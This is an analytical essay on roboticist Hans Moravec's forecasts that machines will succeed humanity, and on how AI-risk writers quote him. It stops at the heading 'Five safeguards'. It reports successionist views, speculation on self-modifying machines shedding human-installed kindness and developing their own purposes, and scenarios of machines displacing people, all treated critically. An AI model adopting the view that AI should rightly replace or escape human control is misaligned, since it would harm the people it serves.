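# Hans Moravec's robot successors and their use as warnings in writing on AI risk

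## Who Moravec is and how a quotation can misrepresent him

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. Outside robotics, readers know him for two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), in which he predicts that machines will match human intelligence, then exceed it, and eventually take humanity's place. He does not regard this as a disaster, because he thinks of the machines as humanity's children. Many people who do regard it as a disaster have quoted him, most famously Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who drew on *Robot* in a 2000 essay about dangerous technologies. It is legitimate for these writers to use Moravec's forecast as a warning, though it is easy to do badly. Whether they misrepresent him depends on what each writer copied, cut and added.

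### Life and work

Moravec was born in Kautzen, Austria, on 30 November 1948, moved to Montreal in 1953 and built his first robot at the age of ten, out of tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to his own *Biography*. He studied mathematics and computer science at Canadian universities and went to Stanford in 1971. He finished his doctorate, on a robot that could see, in 1980. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) describes a cart the size of a card table, with a television camera and a radio link to a computer. The computer compared successive pictures, used the apparent shifts of objects to work out where they stood, and planned a path around them. The cart then rolled about a metre and stopped while the computer started again, so each metre took ten to fifteen minutes. It completed several 20-metre indoor courses in about five hours each. Outdoors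 it swerved around two obstacles and hit a third.

The slowness shaped his later predictions. Moravec (1998), in the *Preface* to *Robot*, recalls disagreeing with John McCarthy, the founder of the Stanford laboratory, who thought existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec had watched a computer take seconds to touch every point of a million-point picture, and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human sight does vastly more in a tenth of a second. He concluded that machines needed about a million times more computing power, and he began to estimate when falling prices would make up the difference. In 1978 he thought a crash programme might reach humanlike performance in ten years. In his 1988 book he expected it in forty years, on personal computers costing ten thousand dollars. In 1998 he again expected it in forty years, a decade later than his previous date, but on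 computers costing a thousand dollars. He called his schedule for robots "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

From 1980 to 2005 he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. Much of its funding came from the US Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, a company that makes camera-guided industrial vehicles. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) that, at 77, he still regards replacement by AI as a natural change of generations and not as an evil.

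Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* in October 1988, and nobody disputes that date. Moravec's second book, *Robot*, is dated both 1998 and 1999, which can look like a mistake. Moravec's *Biography* gives November 1998, his web page for *ROBOT* (1998) gives 15 October of that year, and the library magazine Booklist (1998) reviewed the book on 1 November. But librarians at East Carolina University catalogue Moravec's *Robot* (1999) under the later year.

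An old publishing custom very probably explains this. Notabilia's *trade custom of pre dating* (2012), on Princeton's rare-books blog, quotes a rule that John Nichols recorded in 1812: a book not ready before November takes the date of the following year. Anthony Haynes, of the publisher Continuum, described the same custom in a letter to *Times Higher Education* about books due out around 2000. Dick Margulis, a commenter on Language Log's *A message from the future* (2012), says the modern cut-off is 1 October and the motive is to make the book look new. Every account of *Robot*'s release puts it after that cut-off. Citations of *Robot* (1998) and *Robot* (1999) refer to the same book.

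### The terms

*Succession* is the replacement of humans by machines as the leading form of intelligent life. Moravec calls the machines that would succeed us *mind children*. Reviewing *Robot* for the science fiction magazine *Analog*, Tom Easton writes that robots are to our minds what children are to our bodies. Since the mind is what makes us most human, he argues, the robots would be our children in the more important sense (Easton 1999, *The Reference Library*).

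*Uploading*, which Moravec and Joy also call "downloading", means moving a person's mind from the brain into a computer. It differs from succession by mind children because an uploaded person, unlike a robot, began as a human being. Moravec expected both. The philosopher Émile Torres thinks current debate blurs the difference. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) separates people who would hand the world to AI from people who want to become posthuman themselves. Torres objects that the popular label "AI successionism" covers only the first group, although the biological species would disappear under both groups' plans.

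That label, *successionism*, refers to the view that succession would be good or that people should accept it. The label is recent, and Moravec did not use it in these books. Torres quotes a stronger definition from the journalist Sigal Samuel, who says successionists also think it is wrong to hold the machines back or even to align them with human values. Samuel's definition only partly fits Moravec, who approved of succession but also proposed ways to make some machines look after people first.

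An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Succession would count as extinction if it left no humans alive. Moravec would deny that it ruined humanity's prospects, because he thinks the machines would carry them forward. *Writing on AI risk* here means books, essays, papers and posts whose authors argue that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently take away its control of its own future, and that people should try to prevent this.

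### What a quotation from Moravec can show

A writer may quote Moravec as a forecaster, to show that machines are likely to displace us. He built robots for a living, so his expectation that they will is some evidence for it. Because he welcomed the prospect, he was not exaggerating a danger to win support for stopping it. But he had also wanted thinking machines since childhood, and people tend to expect what they want, and to expect it soon. In the *Preface* he concedes that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not arrived. A reader weighing the forecast should know about his enthusiasm.

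Another writer may want to show that some of the people making intelligent machines would be content to see humanity replaced. This requires evidence that they approve of the outcome, not just that they predict it. In *Handing over humanity*, the essayist Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who is at least as sure of the loss of control as Moravec is but does not welcome it. He expects AI to rule over humanity permanently, but says "It's not my preferred outcome" and that what he fears most is that everyone might die.

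Moravec, by contrast, says in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* that he is "not as alarmed as many" by the possibility that robots will displace us from existence. One roboticist's example shows that this attitude exists in the field, but not that it is common. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) suggests why it might become more common. Kulveit argues that people who know the case for danger and still speed the technology along feel a tension between the two, and that a story in which AIs are our children and rightly inherit the world relieves it. Kulveit offers this as a hypothesis about why the view spreads, and leaves the question of whether the view is true mostly to an appendix.

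The remaining use is to borrow an argument. Kulveit states the central one: if minds much more powerful than ours come to exist, it is hard to see why we would stay in control, and the future would be unlikely to reflect our values by default. Someone can accept every step and be either pleased or appalled. Moravec's feelings and motives have no bearing on whether the premises are true or the conclusion follows.

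A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* makes a related point against Kulveit, that explaining a belief by the comfort it brings can become an attack on the person who holds it. The commenter notes that belief in AI risk could be explained the same way, by the pleasure of having a secret and momentous insight. So when a writer quotes Moravec only for his reasoning, leaving out his approval does little harm, though omitting a premise can do a great deal.

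### Five questions to ask of a quotation

Suppose a fictional engineer named Dale had written: "If the county drops the toll, the new bridge will put every ferryman out of work within ten years, and I shall be glad, because the river drowns them young and the county can afford their pensions."

An opponent of the bridge could quote Dale fairly: "Dale expects the bridge to 'put every ferryman out of work within ten years' if the county drops the toll. He would be glad, since the work is deadly, and he thinks the county can afford pensions. I doubt the pensions will ever come, and I think the bridge is a mistake." The same opponent could misrepresent him by writing: "Even Dale, who designed the bridge, warns that it 'will put every ferryman out of work within ten years'."

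Every word inside the quotation marks of the second version is Dale's. But the toll has gone, so a forecast about one policy has become a forecast about the bridge. Dale's gladness has gone too, along with the drownings and the pensions. And "warns" is the opponent's word, placed so that it reads as a report of Dale's own attitude. Checking a quotation against the printed text would catch none of this. For Moravec the check has to include five questions:

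1. Did the writer copy the words accurately, with any cut marked?
2. Did the writer keep Moravec's conditions? Some of his predictions are conditional forecasts: they say what will happen if something else holds, such as a completely free market.
3. Did the writer report that Moravec approves? This takes very little room. The description of Moravec's *Robot* (1998) in a listing by the Social Science Research Council manages it in three words: "Moravec embraces it".
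4. Did the writer report the safeguards he proposed and his reason for approving?
5. Did the writer mark where his or her own judgement begins? A Spanish headline shows how to do this briefly. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, presents the forecast of 1988 as one that now worries "los expertos", which leaves the worry with the experts and does not lend it to Moravec.

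The question about conditions needs the most care, because Moravec's hedges vary from sentence to sentence. In the *Preview* he treats the development of intelligent machines as inevitable "barring cataclysms", and says that they "could" displace us from existence. A writer who changed that "could" to "will" would seem to have overstated him. Yet a few lines later he writes of arranging a comfortable retirement "before we fade away", and does not hedge about the fading. A fair reader has to read the sentences around a quotation before deciding that a writer has dropped a condition.

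How much an omission matters depends on why the writer is quoting Moravec. A writer who wants to show what builders want has failed completely if his approval of robot successors is missing or wrong. Borrowing his argument fails if the writer omits a condition the argument needs. A short quotation will always leave something out, and the test is whether the reader ends up believing something false about Moravec.

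One way to misrepresent Moravec is to get his prediction wrong. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1988) wrote of *Mind Children* that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec "opts for symbiosis". But in the book's prologue, in a passage collected at organism.earth, Moravec foresees humans "swept away by the tide of cultural change" and replaced by machines of their own making. The reviewer made the prediction sound more reassuring than it is, so alarmed writers are not the only ones who misreport him. The passage can also easily be made to sound bleaker than it is, because the sentence just before it opens by saying that what awaits us is "not oblivion", and a writer who starts the quotation one sentence late leaves that out.

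A quotation may also mislead readers about what Moravec wanted. A writer would cause this mistake by presenting him as warning about robots, or as hoping they would kill people. He wanted robots to support people through a long old age.

A writer can report both Moravec's prediction and his wish correctly, and call the outcome a catastrophe, without misrepresenting him. Kulveit thinks successionist ideologies are "both false and dangerous". This is a disagreement with Moravec about what is good, and accurate quotation would not resolve it.

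A fair description is hardest to tell from a misrepresentation when it already contains a judgement. Moravec calls the machines "ourselves in more potent form". A critic who writes that he predicts the end of humanity means the biological species, while Moravec thinks a machine could carry on what matters in humanity. Both describe the forecast correctly. The critic misrepresents Moravec only if readers conclude that he, too, expects nothing of humanity to survive, and a clause giving his reason for thinking otherwise is enough to prevent this.

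## Mind Children: machines as humanity's offspring

In *Mind Children* and articles from the same years, Moravec argues that humanity could outlive its own species. He expects machines to match human abilities within about fifty years because computing power grows at a steady rate. He also argues that culture has been taking over from genes as the way one generation passes its inheritance to the next. Machines that can build and improve themselves will complete that change, because culture will then no longer need human bodies. Since he considers culture the larger part of what we are, he concludes that the human line will continue in the machines.

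A reader can accept the forecasts about machines and still reject the conclusion, which depends on a claim about what humanity consists of.

### From the retina to the genetic takeover

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, estimated how much computing a human mind needs. He started from the retina, because biologists understood it better than any other large part of the nervous system and because computer-vision programs already did similar work. About a million nerve fibres carry its results to the brain. Each delivers about ten results a second, and a program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one of them:

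1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec's estimate for the retina, a billion instructions per second, was about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. The brain has some 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise. This gave ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain, or about a million desk computers. Since the start of the century, the computing power a dollar could buy had grown a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take forty years, the period he gave in his 1988 forecast.

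The compromise factor looks like the weakest number here, but at that rate of growth, a tenfold error moves the date by only about seven years. Moravec takes a bigger risk in assuming that the right programs will arrive along with the speed. He expected them to come mainly from robotics, where engineers would add abilities in roughly the order animals evolved them.

*Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), a referee's letter to Harvard University Press with John McCarthy's initials in its file name, recommends publication. In the attached notes, the referee calls the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". The referee also complains that many of the ideas for building extremely small computers involve wishful thinking that Moravec does not sufficiently acknowledge.

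Moravec's argument about culture starts with learning, which he regards as a faster kind of evolution. Evolution needs a new body for each experiment, while learning only changes the connections between an animal's nerve cells. People pass on what they learn through language and store it outside their bodies in books and computers. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, concludes that humans have two forms of heredity, biological and cultural, and that the cultural one already holds far more information.

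Timothy Waring, an economist at the University of Maine, and his ecologist colleague Zachary Wood have since defended a version of this premise. According to Nautilus, they argue that culture has overtaken genetics as the main force in human evolution because cultural practices spread faster than genes can. Their claim is about what shapes human beings, so it does not support the idea that culture could continue without them.

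Moravec called the last stage of the process a "genetic takeover", a term he borrowed from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith's book of that title, summarised on the web page *Genetic Takeover*, offers an alternative to the primordial soup theory of life's origin. It proposes that the first genes were clay crystals, which copied their own irregularities as they grew. In his account, organic molecules became part of this clay-based life, later became able to copy themselves, and eventually no longer needed the clay.

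*A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a web page about popular accounts of his work, quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins's illustration of how a clay could evolve, which Dawkins called one of his "little flights of fancy". Suppose one kind of clay tends to dam streams. The pool behind the dam dries out, and the wind carries the dust to another stream, where it seeds more of the same clay. The clay spreads because of what it does to its surroundings, as a successful gene does.

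According to the same page, Moravec made genetic takeover the theme of his talk at the first conference on artificial life, in 1987. The published version is Moravec (1989), *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*. In his version of the idea, people take the place of the clay. Culture still depends on them completely, but every year their machines do more of the work of maintaining it. Moravec writes in the book that "the new genetic takeover will be complete" when the machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves.

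The comparison helps to explain how a new carrier of inheritance could displace an old one, but it gives no reason to think that the old one survives in any sense worth caring about. If Cairns-Smith was right, life on Earth began with clay, yet nobody would say that the clay lives on in us. Moravec needs his further claim that culture is most of what we are to make the machines our heirs, because then what they would carry is already ours. He supports this claim by comparing amounts of information, which is a poor guide to importance, since a telephone directory contains more information than a love letter.

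### Loss and inheritance in the prologue

The best-known sentence of the prologue combines loss and inheritance. In it, humanity has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change" and "usurped by its own artificial progeny". "Swept away" describes a loss, and a tide is a force that nobody directs. "Usurped" is harsher, since a usurper takes a place without any right to it. But the usurpers are "progeny", and children normally take their parents' place. A writer who ends the quotation at "change" keeps the loss but omits the idea that the machines are humanity's children. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a hostile essay in The New Atlantis, has "a tide" in its epigraph where the collection at organism.earth has "the tide", a small slip that doesn't change the meaning.

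In the sentences that follow, Moravec mostly uses the language of child-rearing. He says today's machines need the "parental care" due to any newborn, but within a century will "mature" into beings as complex as we are. When he returns to the subject of loss, he now says that "our DNA", rather than humanity, will be "out of a job", having lost an evolutionary race. Most readers will find that loss easier to accept.

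Yet Moravec has just written that the machines could carry on "our cultural evolution" and do so "without us, and without the genes that built us". By writing "our", he claims the machines' future as humanity's own, even though he concedes that it could proceed with no humans in it, so his argument depends on culture remaining ours after we are gone.

Moravec later claims that little need be lost in the "passing of the torch". This image is much gentler than the tide, since a runner hands over a torch on purpose and the flame stays the same. But "need" implies only that the machines could preserve what matters about us, which is weaker than a prediction that they will. Preservation might also involve very little. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec says that our biological heritage will not be lost because it "will be safely stored in libraries at least", but people do not usually think that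 a species has survived when a library holds its genes.

By the end of the book, Moravec recommends a course of action. Borrowing Dawkins's image of natural selection as a blind watchmaker, he says that humans have "acquired partial sight" and can now guide the watchmaker's hand. He describes the book as an argument for nudging that hand towards better vision, though he admits that we see the road "only dimly" and that it hides difficulties as well as rewards. Writers who quote only his line about the tide make him sound as if he were just reporting an irresistible event, when he was also urging people to help it along.

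### The robot surgeon

Moravec wanted more than heirs for personal reasons, and he saw uploading as the answer to two problems. The first was that much of what a person has learned dies with them, whereas their genes usually survive because relatives share them, as he points out in the book. The second was that he didn't like the idea of being outclassed. In *After Life* he imagines long-lived humans staring stupidly at machines that have to describe their discoveries in baby-talk.

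In Moravec's story, the reader is the patient, fully conscious on an operating table beside a computer that has no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain to scan the top few millimetres. The surgeon uses the scan and a thorough knowledge of how brains work to write a program that imitates this layer, then adjusts the program until its signals match those of the living tissue almost perfectly.

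The patient receives a button. While she presses it, electrodes in the hand feed the program's output to the rest of her brain in place of the layer's own. She should notice no difference as she presses it, lets go and presses it again. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the useless cells. The hand sinks a little and begins on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and her mind is running on the computer, without having lost its train of thought. The surgeon lifts the hand away and the old body dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient opens her eyes in a new one.

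The story implies that the patient survives the loss of any one layer, that no layer is special, and that she therefore survives the loss of them all. The button cannot establish the first of these claims, although it seems to. If the program sends the rest of her brain the same signals as the old tissue did, she will report no difference, whatever has happened to her. The button therefore tests whether the copy is accurate, not whether an accurate copy of a whole brain would be the same person.

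In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) distinguishes two views of what a person is. On the first, which he calls body identity, a person is the particular stuff of a human body and survives only while that stuff keeps its continuity. He prefers the second, pattern identity, on which a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body" and whatever supports the process is "mere jelly". The gradual surgery therefore serves to persuade the reader, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. In the same essay, he offers "the squeamish" a scan of the whole brain all at once, and holds that a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original.

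He tests the two views on an imaginary matter transmitter, which scans a traveller, takes the body apart and sends a description to a receiver, where a machine builds the same body out of local atoms. The transmitter kills the traveller if body identity is right, but the traveller survives if pattern identity is right. Moravec also considers what happens if two receivers pick up the signal. He compares a person to a message, which remains one message however many books print it. He says that two fresh copies are one person, so destroying either one right away kills nobody, but that after a year of separate lives they are two people and killing either is murder.

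This position is consistent, but hard to believe from the copy's point of view. A copy that woke a second ago and learned that it was the spare would surely object. Moravec expects this objection and attributes it to an instinct left over from a past in which everyone had only one body. He compares it to the fear of flying. But we can call that fear excessive because we have accident statistics, whereas the only ground for calling the copy's fear excessive is pattern identity, which is the point in dispute. The 1986 referee was right to suggest that Moravec "elaborate" his chapter on this question.

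*Pattern Identity*, an essay in the Anarchist Library that places the book's version of the theory on pages 116 to 122, raises the separate question of what evidence there is that anyone could carry out an upload. Moravec's theory cannot provide any. He might be right about what would count as surviving even if the surgeon needed to perform the upload were impossible to build.

### Why replacement looks like survival

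If Moravec's pattern-identity view is right, people who upload their minds will outlive the human species. The Kirkus reviewer who came away expecting symbiosis was probably thinking of this part of the book, since the review lists robotic copies of our minds among the book's attractions. Pattern identity also offers something to people who never upload.

Leithauser's *New Yorker* review, *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), quotes a passage in which Moravec imagines a simulator that could model the whole surface of the Earth atom by atom and run time backwards. The people in it, Moravec writes, would be "as real as you or me", though imprisoned there. On this view, a machine that remembered someone in enough detail would keep that person alive, which helps explain how Moravec could think that so little need be lost.

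But the machines would have to want to resurrect dead humans. The 1986 essay concedes that a superintelligent being that holds a person in its thoughts need not model every detail and may skip the boring parts. The New Atlantis asks why anyone should expect such beings to resurrect the dead even if they could, given that love and curiosity are human characteristics.

In the plainest kind of succession, robots that were never human take over. Moravec argued that in the very long run it makes "no ultimate difference" whether the machines carry our heritage alone or together with copies of us. To survive among competitors, he wrote in 1986, an immortal being must keep changing in directions it did not choose, until its original heritage has been "nibbled away". Uploaded humans and robots would face the same pressures and end up indistinguishable, "shaped by the universe and not by ourselves".

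This premise equally supports a gloomier conclusion. If both lines end up shaped by the universe rather than by us, perhaps neither has carried us forward. Leithauser had a similar worry about uploading alone, and wondered whether man might make himself extinct on the day he made himself immortal. Moravec accepts much of this. In *After Life* he expects uploaded people to exchange memories until they remember mostly other people's experiences, and until life, death and identity lose their present meaning. He calls this a change and not an ending. But uploading looked like survival because it preserved a person's own pattern, and by that standard it is hard to see how anyone has survived.

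Even if the two lines converged, that might take millions of years. Someone alive at the time of the takeover would care a great deal whether she would be uploaded or merely replaced.

### A parent's reasons

People who do not upload their minds can take comfort only in seeing the machines as humanity's children. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec describes machines that evolve among us, learn our skills, share our goals and are shaped by our values. He says they can be seen as "the children of our minds".

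Moravec is right that parenthood does not require shared genes. Adoptive parents pass on a language, habits and often a view of life, and nobody thinks they have less reason than other parents to be glad when their children flourish. If a machine could think and feel, had grown up among people and had learned what they cared about, it would be arbitrary to refuse to care whether it flourished because it was made of metal. Moravec expected machines to become conscious, and wrote that he already saw "the beginnings of awareness" in robots' internal models of their surroundings.

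But a reason to care about a child is not a reason to let it displace the others. The machines would replace the children humanity already has, who inherit both its genes and its culture. Adopting a child does not give a couple a reason to put their other children out of the house. Ordinary succession is also easier to accept because the parents will die anyway, whereas the human species has no fixed lifespan.

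Moravec would reply, in part, that nobody would be displaced at once, since he expected the machines to keep humans in comfort for a long time, a plan he worked out in *Robot*. He also thought that we were already poorly suited to our present condition. In an interview quoted by Elon University, he says that evolution prepared us for villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but we live among millions of strangers and do work that we have to be trained for. Giving up technology would mean that "most of us would starve", so he proposes changing ourselves and building "robot children" suited to the new conditions. This is a fair argument against returning to village life, but it does not show that people who keep their technology must also build their own replacements.

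The argument from parenthood is weakest on values. Human children grow up to disagree with their parents, and parents put up with it, partly because the disagreement has limits. Even a child who rejects everything she was taught will usually be capable of affection, grief and shame. She owes much of these capacities to her genes, the half of the inheritance that Moravec is content to leave in a library. Machines would have to get them entirely from design and upbringing. In the same article where he describes the machines as sharing our goals, Moravec predicts that they will slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own".

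Moravec suggested ways to give robots good dispositions. The simplest is conditioning. The robot receives signals of success or trouble, which Moravec calls pleasure and pain, and learns to repeat behavior that precedes pleasure and avoid behavior that precedes pain. Leithauser quotes the book's example of a "large, dangerous robot" with a detector that sends a pain signal when people are near. The robot would become shy of people, which would make it less likely to injure them.

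*After Life* describes a more ambitious version for robots that can simulate the world around them, including the minds of other beings. If the robot's model of someone showed distress, a module would send a trouble signal, and the robot would learn to act kindly. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from the early 1990s, Moravec extended the idea to love, which he thought would come naturally to a robot that could estimate what made its owner happy and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

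These are sensible proposals for household servants, and Moravec admits that they can go wrong. If warning signals do not weaken enough as they pass along a chain of associations, they can grow into a crippling phobia. Success signals can grow into an addiction in the same way. The book also discusses computer viruses, according to biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children*, a page of readers' notes. But none of his safeguards deals with the larger danger that well-behaved machines might not stay that way once they could redesign themselves.

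Moravec's treatment of boredom shows why a robot's kindness might not last. In a passage reproduced in the readers' notes, a robot knocks on a closed door forever because nothing makes it stop. Moravec proposes a module that sends a weak pain signal at each repetition, which gives the robot "the ability to become bored". In *After Life*, an uploaded person soon uses her new powers to turn down her boredom, because it gets in the way of longer projects. A mind that can do this could presumably turn down its kindness too, if that also got in the way. Moravec also wants the later robots' reasoning to be able to override their instincts "in exceptional circumstances", and kindness would be one of those instincts.

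The New Atlantis goes further and argues that there would be a "radical disjunction" between us and the machines, so that their idea of good might have nothing to do with ours. It compares us to a lemur-like ancestor, which could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified in our world. That seems too strong. The lemur taught us nothing, whereas Moravec's machines would begin with everything humans had written down and might keep some of it. But Moravec needed a reason to expect that they would, and his own account of the long run suggests the opposite. If competition gradually removes whatever does not help a mind survive, concern for humans will last only as long as it helps the machines survive.

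Bostrom later argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that evolution among uploaded minds could lead to a highly undesirable outcome, and that preventing it would require a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. Moravec had advised in 1986 that, since change is inevitable, "we should embrace rather than retard it".

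## Robot: a long retirement, then replacement

In *Robot*, Moravec describes how people might live well while machines overtake them. He expects robots to be doing all productive work by about 2050. Governments would tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension from birth, and laws built into the companies' software would keep the companies obedient. But this arrangement would cover only the Earth. In space, machines and former humans would redesign themselves as they pleased, and Moravec thinks the long-term future belongs to them.

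Much of this is older than the book. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) had already set out the timetable, the pension and the safeguards, and *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) repeated most of it more briefly. The publisher Bantam then cancelled a book-length version called *Mind Age* after Easton had written his review of it, as he recalled in *Moravec's Mind Age* (Easton, 1997). Moravec kept "The Age of Robots" as the title of chapter 5 in the book that Oxford University Press eventually published.

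Reviewers' quotations show that Moravec also kept many of the article's sentences. Walker (1999), in *Download Robot*, quotes the book on beings that will "restructure at will, continually redesigning themselves for the future as they conceive it", exactly as he wrote in 1993. A magazine summary, The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), quotes a shortened form of another sentence from the same pages. The article is therefore a good guide to the chapter, though Moravec changed some numbers and at least one argument for the book.

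### Four generations of universal robot

A universal robot is a general-purpose machine that can do any physical job for which it has a program. In *Universal Robots*, Moravec writes that it will be to the physical world what a universal computer is to the world of information. He expected four generations, each lasting about a decade. The table gives each generation's dates and computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), both from the 1993 article, along with the animals he compares it to in the book.

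| Generation | Dates | MIPS | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Lizard | Finds its way about and handles objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mouse | Learns from experience |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Monkey | Simulates the world before acting |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasons about its simulations |

Moravec writes that a first-generation robot would have "the personality of a washing machine". If part of your kitchen was too cramped for it to finish a job, you would have to rearrange the kitchen or find different software. A second-generation robot would make several false starts and then probably solve the problem itself, through the kind of conditioning he had described in *Mind Children*. Moravec adds that if the conditioning responded to "good!" and "bad!", an owner could slowly train the robot like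 a circus animal.

The third generation would do its trial and error in simulation. A robot could rehearse a new task many times before touching anything, and if its simulation included people, it could watch someone work and imitate them. A fourth-generation robot would also have a reasoning program that could query the simulation. If told that water was running in the bathtub, it would simulate the tub filling, predict the overflow and go to turn off the tap. It could accept instructions as broad as "make a smarter robot", and people would then no longer design the machines' successors.

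Moravec gives a plausible account of how one generation of robots leads to the next. In each decade, supercomputers at the factory do the hard learning under human supervision and pass the results to the robots as fixed programs. Ten years later, robots can carry computers that powerful and do the learning themselves.

The last figure in the table looks like a mistake. Moravec has computing power growing a thousandfold every twenty years, or about thirtyfold every decade. The first three generations fit this rate, but the fourth has only three times the power of the third. The fourth generation's figure is also well below the ten million MIPS that Moravec calculates for a human brain elsewhere in the same article. The 1994 version gives the fourth generation 30,000,000 MIPS, which fits both the growth rate and the brain estimate.

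By the time of *Robot*, Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing speed tenfold, to 100 million MIPS. Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, reports that he based his argument on personal computers, which felt sluggish when they had much more than a megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. Buyers had kept manufacturers close to that ratio. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, and by the same ratio it needs 100 million MIPS. The argument is ingenious, but what computer buyers will tolerate is weak evidence about brains.

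The tenfold increase hardly moved his dates. In the preface Moravec mentions only "a slight rise in the estimated difficulty", which he says faster growth in computer power has partly offset. With power then doubling every year, a factor of ten adds little more than three years. He did move the first universal robots to 2010, the end of the decade he had allowed for them in 1993, but they had not appeared by then. He expected humanlike reasoning to follow by about 2040.

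Each generation takes a decade because Moravec matched the animals' brains to steadily rising computer power. But evolution's pace was uneven. By his own figures, our ancestors took three hundred million years to get from something like an insect to something like a lizard, and only fifty million to get from monkey to human. If the difficulty of writing the programs followed evolution's timing more closely than it followed brain size, the early robots would arrive later than scheduled and the later ones would come in quick succession. Moravec himself suspected that his schedule was wrong in both ways.

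Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, had "the gravest doubts" about the whole timetable, mainly because of software. The simplest everyday inference may draw on anything a person knows, and nobody can write all of that down for a machine. He says this is why the best medical program will prescribe penicillin for a broken bicycle. In the 1993 article, Moravec addresses this problem by arguing that a robot with a good simulator needs far fewer written facts. It can find out that an unattended bath overflows by running the simulation. The difficulty is then to build the simulator, which has to recognise almost everything the robot meets and predict how it will behave. Moravec thought engineers could do this by collecting data from real robots at work, so his third generation depends on earlier ones already being in use.

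Holt also asks who would pay for a robot that can do everything a human can, when humans can already be produced cheaply and without skilled labour. Moravec's best reply is his sequence of robot generations. Customers only have to want a robot cleaner or warehouse worker slightly better than last year's, not a mechanical human.

### The end of work and the pension

Earlier waves of automation moved people into new jobs, and Moravec expects this to continue for a while. In time, almost all humans might work to amuse other humans while robots grow the food and make the goods. He argues that such an economy would break down. Entertainers and hairdressers can earn a living today because people who work in farming and manufacturing spend their wages on them. Robots don't buy entertainment or haircuts, so once they have replaced those workers, money flows into farming and manufacturing but stops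 coming out. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

The owners of the automated industries would still have money to spend, and everyone else would live by serving this hereditary class of shareholders. Moravec doubts that voters would put up with it. He mentions a proposal by James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec himself would prefer to extend Social Security, the American state pension. The government would tax robot companies, pay the money out as pensions and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". He admits that the payment could go by another name, but he likes the symbolism of "pension" because he is describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

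The word "retirement" is a hint of the replacement to come, because retirement is the last stage of a life. A reader who took Moravec's scheme for an ordinary welfare proposal would miss this.

In the 1993 article, Moravec wrote that shareholders might collect dividends indefinitely, even under total automation. *We, robots?* (Dewdney, 1999) reports that in *Robot* he instead predicts the end of capitalism within a century, because a company that wastes resources on paying its owners will lose to one that doesn't. The Futurist describes the companies as "owned only nominally by people". If this is right, Albus's plan fails, since stock in a company that cannot afford dividends is worth nothing. Taxes would still work, provided that every competitor had to pay them. People would therefore rely much more on government in the later version.

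Governments would also compete with one another. Moravec expects big countries to lose importance and people to live in small communities he calls tribes, which would tax the companies and share out the proceeds. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away and would have to learn "modesty of expectation". He also suggests that poorer countries could attract the same companies with lower taxes. This would be good for those countries, as he says, but it would also give each community a reason to undercut its neighbours, and he does not say what would stop this from shrinking the pension.

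Moravec is more cheerful than most writers about life without work. He argues that hunter-gatherers in fertile areas spent an afternoon fishing or picking berries, lived on the food for several days and spent the rest of the time with their children and friends. He concludes that humans are well prepared to be idle rich and that the working week goes against our nature. His modern example is the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers do the work robots would do and most citizens seem content, a result he calls "paradise with plumbing".

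Case found these chapters on the near future the most interesting in the book, and agreed that most people would be unemployable at any wage within Moravec's forty years, but he disagreed about which jobs would go first. Moravec pictures the workforce as a triangle, with robots entering at the broad base of unskilled jobs and pushing people upward until they leave through the top. Case replied that computers were removing the middle, the managers and skilled production workers, and leaving the jobs that were too complex for a machine and the jobs that weren't worth building a machine to do.

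### Five safeguards

The pension lasts only while the companies keep paying it, and Moravec expected them to become far more intelligent than the people they supported. He therefore proposed several ways to control the companies.

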